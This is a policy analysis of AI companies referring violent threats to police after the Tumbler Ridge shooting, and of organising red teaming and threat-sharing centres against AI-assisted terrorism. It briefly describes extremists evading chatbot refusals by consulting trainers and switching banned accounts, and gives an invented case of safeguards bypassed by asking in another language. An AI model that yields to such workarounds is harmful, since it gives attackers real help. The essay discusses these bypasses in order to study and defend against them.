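British Columbia's government, survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI in the United States. The province argues that the company should have warned the police. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the lawsuits. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (CityNews, 2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the attacker's chat logs, with narrow redactions of material such as weapons advice. The logs should help outsiders judge whether the threat looked credible in June 2025, which they cannot establish from OpenAI's account alone. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce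 documents about the case.

### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the process:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and do. They include classifiers, which sort text into categories such as "violent threat", and AI models that reason about the content.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the alert, find a violation or ask for a closer look.
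3. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account and tries to stop the user from opening another. The user can appeal.
4. Investigators assess the most worrying cases against a structured set of criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
5. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

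OpenAI still uses the word "imminent", and outsiders cannot tell how its reviewers interpret it. If they would now refer an account to the police eight months before an attack, they must be interpreting the word loosely.

| Company | Published threshold for alerting police | Known referrals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user names no target, means or time | More than 200 in July to September 2026 |
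| Anthropic | None found, though its policies allow disclosure | Two reported cases, six weeks apart |
| Google | None found for Gemini users | No figures found |

Google's general policy on government requests lets it give information to an agency if it reasonably believes that this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. The policy does not cover what Google does when its own staff find a threat.

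*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases in which Anthropic reported a user to the police. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The user later said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. Six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office. Anthropic reported her and deputies arrested her, but she said she had been using Claude as a diary. Brinsa objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows who decides to report a user, how quickly or by what standard, though he does not object to either report. A published policy should include how quickly the company reports threats, because a real attacker in the first case could have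 acted over the weekend.

OpenAI did not break down its referral figure by country or type of threat, say how many referrals led to charges, or compare the figure with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). In one earlier case, OpenAI alerted the FBI to a Florida man's plan to kill his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). In another, Brazilian police held a farmer for 54 days on suspicion of planning to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal because they might show whether both sides were treating the conversation as fiction.

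Governments made 28 emergency requests for OpenAI's user data in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The company made about seven times as many referrals in the following three months. Police evidently learn of most of these threats because a company decides to tell them, so the company's threshold for reporting matters more than how well it answers official requests.

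### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. A classifier catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 990 correct alerts and about 1.2 million false ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand is correct. As in the earlier example of terrorist videos, false alerts far outnumber correct ones because real cases are so rare.

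Human review removes many of the false alerts. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the real planners and wrongly pass on 1% of the other people flagged. They would refer 891 planners and 12,000 innocent people, so about 7% of the people referred would be planners. But at ten minutes an alert, the company would need 5,000 full-time reviewers to check one week's alerts.

Repeated signals also help, since somebody planning an attack may return to the subject. Waiting for a second alert would leave only about 1,200 innocent users flagged if the classifier's mistakes were independent, but they rarely are. A crime novelist or historian of terrorism who triggers one alert will probably trigger another. The last two rows therefore assume that a fifth of the innocent users flagged once are flagged again.

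| Invented case | Planners flagged or referred | Innocent people flagged or referred | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 990 | 1,200,000 | 0.08% |
| Classifier and human review | 891 | 12,000 | 7% |
| Two alerts, independent mistakes | 980 | 1,200 | 45% |
| Two alerts, a fifth of mistakes repeated | 980 | 240,000 | 0.4% |
| The same, with human review | 882 | 2,400 | 27% |

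A company that waits for a second alert will miss anyone who reveals a plan only once or attacks before the second one. The table doesn't include these missed cases. Banning a user also makes repeated signals harder to find. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account and then failed to connect her with her other one.

OpenAI has developed "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones, to help ChatGPT respond safely. In OpenAI's own tests, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. If reviewers also relied on them to decide whom to report to the police, a mistake in a summary could count against an innocent user for months.

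Whether 7% is good enough depends on what a referral achieves. If each correct referral prevented one death on average, police would have to look into about 14 people to save a life, which many people would accept, compared with about 1,200 if the classifier were used alone. OpenAI makes roughly 15 referrals a week, far fewer than in any row of the table. Its reviewers may be very selective, or there may be far fewer identifiable planners than the example assumes, but nobody can tell which without knowing the outcomes of the referrals.

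### The case for a duty to report

Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested GAO's covert test of chatbots, has called for AI companies to report illegal activity. The argument for requiring them to report is strongest when a company has already read the conversation and recognised the danger. The company then knows about a danger that the potential victims do not, and has commercial reasons to stay silent, since reports may frighten customers and attract lawsuits. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, argues that the gap between OpenAI's promises and its concrete plans shows that enforceable duties are needed.

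A duty to report all illegal activity would cover people who ask about buying drugs or working without a visa, and they would greatly outnumber terrorists.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it learns of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty applies if the crime is likely, even if it isn't imminent. It is uncertain whether a private chatbot conversation counts as hosting, and settling that question might achieve more in Europe than writing a new law.

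Companies could also voluntarily cooperate more, as OpenAI has offered to do in Canada. They can change voluntary rules quickly after a mistake, but they can weaken them just as quickly, and the rules don't bind a company that never adopted them.

### The objections

Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, has warned against letting AI companies become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement", The Straits Times reports. People tell chatbots things they might not tell a friend, including violent thoughts they don't intend to act on. If they expect a police visit, some will stop asking for help, including people a good answer might have calmed.

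Mistakes will probably also affect some groups more than others. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that software for detecting abusive language was more likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. A classifier trained largely on jihadist propaganda could flag innocent Muslims who discuss religion or war. If its error rate were 0.3% for one group and 0.1% for everyone else, members of that group would be three times as likely to face an unjustified review.

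In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026) argues that a duty to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police, but that if companies keep their reporting thresholds private, the public can't judge whether the system works. Both points are right, and they suggest requiring companies to disclose more about their decisions, but not to report every alert.

Reporting is also limited because determined attackers can move to an open-weight model, which no company monitors. But the known cases suggest that many people keep using commercial chatbots. The Tumbler Ridge attacker used ChatGPT again despite a ban, and the woman in Florida typed her threat into a chatbot under an account that police could trace. Reporting will probably catch lone actors, especially impulsive people and beginners, more often than organised groups.

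### Lessons from therapists, banks and child protection

In the Tarasoff case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Many other states adopted similar duties, while some only permit therapists to give a warning. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that the duties had increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Other differences between the states could also explain the result, so the study gives reason to worry about side effects but doesn't reliably measure them.

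New York adopted a broader rule in 2013, requiring mental health professionals to report patients likely to cause serious harm so that officials could take their guns. The New York Times found in 2014 that the resulting list had about 34,500 people on it, fewer than 300 of whom held gun permits. An AI company's reviewer would probably find the risk of harm harder to judge than therapists do, because therapists meet their patients and the reviewer sees only text, often from someone whose identity is uncertain.

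American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury and may not tell the customer. Banks and other businesses, including casinos and securities firms, filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group that wants lighter rules, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of reports. Investigators can use a report without telling the bank, so the share they use may be higher. Regulators can fine a bank for missing a suspicious payment but rarely punish it for reporting an innocent one. An AI company under the same pressure would have good reason to forward many more of its false alerts.

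Child protection is the closest existing model, because American law requires online companies to report sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. It says the reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews them and passes them to the police. A similar clearing house could compare threats from several AI companies. But an abuse image is illegal in itself and software can recognise known copies, whereas the same violent sentence could be part of a plan for an attack or part of a novel.

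That law does not require companies to search for the material. If a government forced a company to search, American courts might treat the company as the government's agent and exclude evidence it found without a warrant. Limiting the duty to what companies find avoids this problem, but the burden then falls only on companies that search.

### Where to set the threshold

The record supports a duty to report that is narrower than Hassan's, with a lower threshold than the one OpenAI used in 2025. A company should report a user when a trained person has read the whole exchange and concluded that the user probably intends serious violence, even if the attack may be months away. This is a demanding standard, and the Tumbler Ridge account might not have met it. In less certain cases, a company can end the conversation, direct the user to help or, for a teenager, tell a parent, all of which do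 less harm than a police report if the suspicion is wrong.

Any threshold for calling the police also needs checking against the cases it missed. Police could ask companies whether people charged with serious violence had accounts that they flagged but did not refer. If reviewers had read and dismissed many of those people's conversations, the threshold would be too high. If the software had never flagged the conversations, lowering the threshold would make little difference.

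## How could permanent assessment and preparedness be organised?

Permanent preparedness for AI-assisted terrorism would need regular tests of models, a way for companies and governments to warn one another, and officials required to act on what they learn. Parts of this exist, mostly as one-off tests, voluntary forums and orders that a later government can revoke. Nathan Heath, Antonia Juelich and Ryan Brobst have each proposed improvements, as has Rebecca Hersman, a GovAI researcher who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They disagree about which attacks deserve attention first.

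### The proposals

Heath recommends regular red teaming focused on terrorism, a "threat intelligence pipeline" for evidence of misuse, and permanent terrorism units inside public AI institutes. He lists institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, China, and countries such as India, Brazil and Japan. He wants steady funding that does not depend on provisions attached to other bills, which legislators can later drop. Political changes can interrupt such work, as happened when the yearly American assessments of AI risks to infrastructure stalled after President Trump revoked the order behind them.

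The units would have plenty to do, because neither the American nor the British testing institute names terrorism as a subject. According to The Indian Express, US officials who vet new models before release worry mainly about software flaws.

Former Boko Haram members told Juelich in interviews that they asked outside trainers for help when a chatbot refused, and changed accounts when a company blocked one. She therefore wants developers to test their safeguards against trained groups that share methods and keep trying, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She also wants companies, governments and researchers to share evidence sooner. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), she urges them to concentrate on an "operational middle ground", the everyday help with weapons, planning and logistics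 that lies between propaganda and weapons of mass destruction. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, similarly call for safety work and regulation that match how extremists use AI in practice.

In Breaking Defense, Brobst asks AI companies to hire terrorism experts, weigh the probability of attacks, and help police and intelligence agencies find accounts that terrorists use, even if the conversations have not yet broken a company's rules. The last request is reasonable when an agency already has a suspect or a specific pattern to look for. Otherwise, companies would be searching the conversations of people whom nobody suspects.

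*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where intelligence officers and company staff with security clearances would share secret information. Hersman illustrates the present arrangements with the events of June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for 18 days over what the company called a narrow way of getting past the safeguards. She argues that the two sides improvised the rules, with no agreed process or shared facts.

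She would start with biological weapons, because companies and governments already have channels for warning each other about cyberattacks but none for biology. Juelich and Brobst would start with the weapons terrorists use now. Work on the two priorities can largely proceed at the same time. Evidence about an engineered virus is likely to be highly classified, so sharing it requires secure buildings and cleared staff, which take years to arrange. Much of the evidence about drones, rifles and homemade bombs comes from company records, court files and interviews. Companies could begin sharing that evidence now, while governments prepare the buildings and staff needed for classified material.

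### Red teaming on a schedule

Heath suggests that AISI, Tech Against Terrorism or a GIFCT working group could help run the tests, with specialists from inside and outside the AI companies. He leaves open the details, which determine whether the results are useful.

The testers should resemble the attackers. GAO's tests with professional investigators and Tech Against Terrorism's tests with single questions do not closely imitate the trained AI units that Juelich describes. A better test would include both novices working alone and a team with a coach, several accounts and permission to compare notes. Developers should not know when the team is active, or their staff might watch more closely than usual.

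The tests should also include a group that uses only ordinary web searches, a comparison GAO's tests lacked. Another group should use an open-weight model with its refusals removed. If that group does as well as the people using a commercial chatbot, stronger safeguards on the commercial chatbot would make little difference to a determined attacker.

Reliable comparisons need many participants. Suppose experts judge 30% of plans workable when participants have only web searches, and testers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. By the standard formula, they would need about 350 people in each group, or about 40 per group to detect a rise to 60%. The largest laboratory trial of novices had 153 participants in total.

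A small team could therefore test every major new model within weeks, and a larger annual trial could estimate uplift. The small team would repeat the questions that earlier models had answered wrongly and keep some questions secret. The developer's safety staff and a few officials would see the full results, and other developers would learn about weaknesses their own models might share. The public would learn the scores, the dates and whether the developer had fixed the problem.

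### How an information sharing centre works

Heath models his pipeline on an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). American companies began setting these up after a 1998 presidential directive encouraged each critical industry to share warnings about attacks. Banks started theirs in 1999. A member that suffers an attack sends the centre a description. Analysts check it, remove details that would identify the victim, compare it with reports from other members, and send all members a warning with advice on defence. Each member then decides how to respond.

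A shared reporting centre is valuable because it can combine reports that look unimportant separately. Suppose a group spreads nine accounts across five AI companies, with no more than two at any one company, and each company investigates only when it finds three that seem connected. No company would investigate, but a centre that received all the reports would see all nine accounts.

Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks these centres have prevented, and some have proved fragile. The centre for American state and local governments relied on federal money until DHS ended its support in September 2025, after which it began charging members. A related DHS programme lets companies and agencies automatically exchange technical signs of cyberattacks. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of signs shared had fallen by 93% in two years, largely because one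 major contributor had stopped sending them. A programme can therefore still have many members after losing most of its useful information.

AI companies already have a small version of such a system. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, worrying new capabilities, and weaknesses in models and safeguards. It concentrates on dangers such as CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Little public information exists about how often members share anything. The Forum's companies made four of the six chatbots that former Boko Haram members named, but the developers of the other two, Grok and DeepSeek, were not members when the agreement was announced.

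In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed a separate AI centre, led by DHS. The centre would share information about threats to AI security among the owners of critical infrastructure, so it would not necessarily cover a terrorist who asks a chatbot about explosives. It is unclear how far DHS has got in setting it up.

### Following one signal

In an invented case, a developer receives requests from three accounts over ten days for help with translating a manual for a captured weapon, modifying a drone to carry more weight, and understanding how small military bases organise their guards. The requests use similar wording. An investigator links the accounts and suspects that one group is behind them.

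The developer first decides whether to report the users to the police. If a reviewer concludes that they probably intend serious violence, the company should report them directly, without waiting for a centre to study the pattern. In this case the reviewer is unsure, because the users could be researchers or members of a recognised army.

The company also has to decide whether to close the accounts. Closing them stops the help but alerts the group that it has been noticed. Leaving them open might reveal more but risks giving the group another useful answer. The company could block dangerous answers and keep the accounts open for three days while it asks the authorities whether they are interested, then close them if it hears nothing.

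Meanwhile, it sends the centre a report. The analysts ask other members to look for the same pattern, and a second developer finds two similar accounts. An analyst with security clearance asks an intelligence agency about the accounts. The agency knows from a secret source that an armed group in the region has recently trained people to use AI. It cannot reveal the source, but it can write a "tear line", a version of the intelligence with the sensitive parts removed, saying only that an organised group is probably responsible.

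| Who | What they learn | What the centre withholds | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other AI developers | The pattern of requests and any weakness in the safeguards | The name of the company that reported it, and the secret intelligence | Whether to search their records, change a safeguard or close accounts |
| Police and intelligence agencies | The region, the kind of attack and how confident the analysts are | Names and conversations, which they must seek from the company | Whether to investigate |
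| Military and emergency planners | The kind of attack and the area at risk | The accounts, the companies and the source | Whether to change guard routines or hospital plans |

Each recipient then responds to the warning differently. The two developers discover that their models refuse the drone question in English but answer it in another language, so they fix this and retest. The country's security service looks for the people behind the accounts. Commanders at nearby bases prepare for drones, and the regional hospital checks that it could treat many blast injuries at once. A month later, the centre asks them all what they did and whether the warning was right.

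The warning could also be wrong. If the users turn out to be students making a film, the centre should send a correction to everyone who received the warning, and the recipients should delete what they stored. Otherwise, the five accounts could remain flagged for suspected terrorism in several companies' files for years.

### Exercises and responsibilities

An arrangement like this would probably fail the first time if nobody had practised it. Leiden University's *Innovating terrorism with AI* (2024) describes a closed workshop that the university, the Dutch counterterrorism coordinator and ICCT held in The Hague in November 2024, where 26 experts from eleven countries imagined how terrorists might use AI. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to a major cyber, biological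 or chemical attack, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios.

Organisers can test people's understanding of the threat by having them imagine an attack, and their ability to respond by running a preparedness exercise. In a tabletop exercise, which Hersman recommends for both daily work and crises, participants receive information in stages and say what they would do next. For example, organisers could give one company a warning at 5 p.m. on a Friday and see whether the right police force has it by midnight. Anthropic did not report the threat against its chief executive until after a weekend, a kind of delay that such an exercise might have exposed in advance.

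Every task also needs an owner who can be blamed if it does not happen. One possible division, for a single country, is this:

| Task | Owner | How often | What should bring it forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written risk assessment | The ministry responsible for counterterrorism | Every year | A deadly attack in which AI played a part |
| Red teaming | The national AI institute | Every major model, with a large trial each year | An open-weight model that matches the best closed ones |
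| Warnings | The sharing centre | Every day | The same pattern at two companies |
| Exercises | The emergency planning agency | Twice a year | A failed exercise, or a new company joining |

The ministry would also have to say, within a fixed time, what it had changed because of each assessment. Officials could base the assessment on an existing template. Heath notes that the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism includes one for assessing AI risks in its voluntary guide for people who work to prevent violent extremism.

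The sharing centre could be inexpensive. Twenty staff at $250,000 each, including offices and equipment, would cost $5 million a year. Split equally among six large developers, that is about $830,000 each, or less than 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Secure computers and large trials would add considerably to the total cost. Developers could fund the centre through a compulsory fee, so that none could threaten to withdraw funding after an embarrassing finding.

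### What aviation security got right and wrong

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration had a red team that often succeeded in getting weapons and bombs past airport security, but nobody had to act on its findings. A member of the team complained that managers had ignored them. In 2003, the US Office of Special Counsel reported that government investigators had found the programme grossly mismanaged, to the point of endangering the public.

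Two months after the attacks, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and a fee on airline tickets to help pay for it. This gave the work a legal basis, a responsible agency and regular income. It also gave later tests more influence. In 2015, news leaked that undercover investigators had got banned items past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The government removed the agency's acting head within hours and ordered new training for screeners. Aviation officials can also respond quickly to new threats. When British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives in August 2006, airports restricted liquids the same day.

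The 67 failures also show that permanent funding does not guarantee good security. The funding is not entirely safe either, because Congress has diverted part of the ticket fee to other purposes since 2013.

Sharing information does not guarantee that a plot will be detected either. On Christmas Day 2009, a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with a bomb in his underwear, although his father had warned American embassy staff about him the month before. The National Counterterrorism Center, which Hersman recommends as a model for protecting Americans' data and bringing agencies together, had access to the warning and to related intelligence, but its analysts did not connect them. The Senate's intelligence committee later listed 14 failures across the government. An AI centre could make the same mistake if it collected reports from every developer without enough analysts to read them.

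The comparison is limited because a government can inspect the airports that all commercial passengers pass through, whereas an attacker can run an open-weight model at home. But AI red teams also need someone with authority over them who must respond to their findings.

### Where the design could fail

Secrecy would exclude many of the people who need the warnings. Hersman expects clearances to be slow and limited to US citizens, but AI companies employ many foreigners. She suggests a small cleared core, one-time briefings for others, and tear lines (the shareable parts of classified reports) for everybody else. An American centre could add allies later, but it could hardly give secrets to DeepSeek, whose chatbot Boko Haram members also reported using. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that "we are only as strong as the weakest one." These are reasons to keep the basic warnings unclassified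 and send them through a body with international membership, such as GIFCT, as Heath suggests.

Hersman also wants firewalls so that officials cannot use what companies share for punitive regulation or law enforcement. Companies would disclose more if they did not fear punishment. But for terrorism, a strict firewall could stop a warning from reaching police who might prevent an attack. The firewall should therefore protect a company that honestly reports a weakness in its own model, but not people plotting violence. Police would receive names through direct referrals or legal orders, and the centre would handle patterns.

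Competition law is a smaller obstacle. Rival companies that pool information may appear to be agreeing on how to treat customers. Hersman points to a 2014 statement by American competition authorities that well-designed sharing can avoid the problem, and suggests combining anonymised data inside the centre. Each company should also decide separately whether to close an account. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share signs of cyberattacks, and Congress could pass a similar law for other misuse. But Congress let the 2015 act lapse for about six weeks in late 2025, so companies might hesitate to rely on a new law if it were also temporary.

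Test results can be dangerous. A GAO director told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the agency's research, and GAO published it without the prompts. Hersman adds that export controls can make it illegal to pass on findings about weapons, so a company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing. Legislators would have to specify who may receive such findings. Red teams could reduce the danger by keeping a model's answers in one secure place and recording elsewhere only what kind of help it gave.

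A new centre might also duplicate the work of existing bodies. GIFCT already runs sessions where staff who deal with terrorist content at different companies discuss threats and possible joint responses. It has also worked on AI policy, analysing 13 sets of AI governance rules and recommendations for a policy brief (GIFCT, 2025). In 2012, a US Senate investigation criticised earlier counterterrorism centres, the state and local fusion centres. It found that their reports were often late or useless, and could not identify any report that had helped to stop an active plot. DHS disputed the findings. Extending GIFCT's work to model misuse would cost less than founding another organisation, but companies would have to agree to send it more than fingerprints of videos. A separate government body would be necessary only for classified material.

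Governments could misuse the system by calling their opponents terrorists. Even in democracies, some terrorist designations are disputed. In July 2025, Britain banned the protest group Palestine Action under terrorism law after activists damaged military aircraft, and police then arrested well over a thousand people, many of them for holding signs in its support. If AI companies had to share signals about every banned group, conversations expressing support for such a group might reach several companies and agencies. Sharing only signals about practical help with killing or injuring people or disabling essential services would avoid much of this problem. It would also exclude most propaganda, which platforms already have other ways to handle.

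The hardest problem is knowing whether permanent assessment and preparedness work, because attacks are rare and nobody can count the ones that were prevented. A centre whose budget depends on terrorism also has a reason to exaggerate the threat, as do the consultants and companies that would sell it tests. CSIS expects AI's effects on terrorism to be gradual and recommends regular reappraisals. These should include whether the centre is still worth its cost.

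Officials could test the centre with the method that exposed failures at the TSA. With the developers' consent, a separate team could open accounts, imitate a terrorist group and record how many of its planted signals the centre detected, how long the warnings took and whether the right people acted. Twenty signals a year would give only a rough measure, since a rise from ten detected to fifteen could be due to chance. The centre would also publish the share of its warnings outside these tests that proved false, so that it could not improve its detection rate by warning about everyone. Its analysts could make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, and outside reviewers could score the predictions each year. The Belfer Center's pre-mortem makes nine such predictions about the first major AI-enabled attack.
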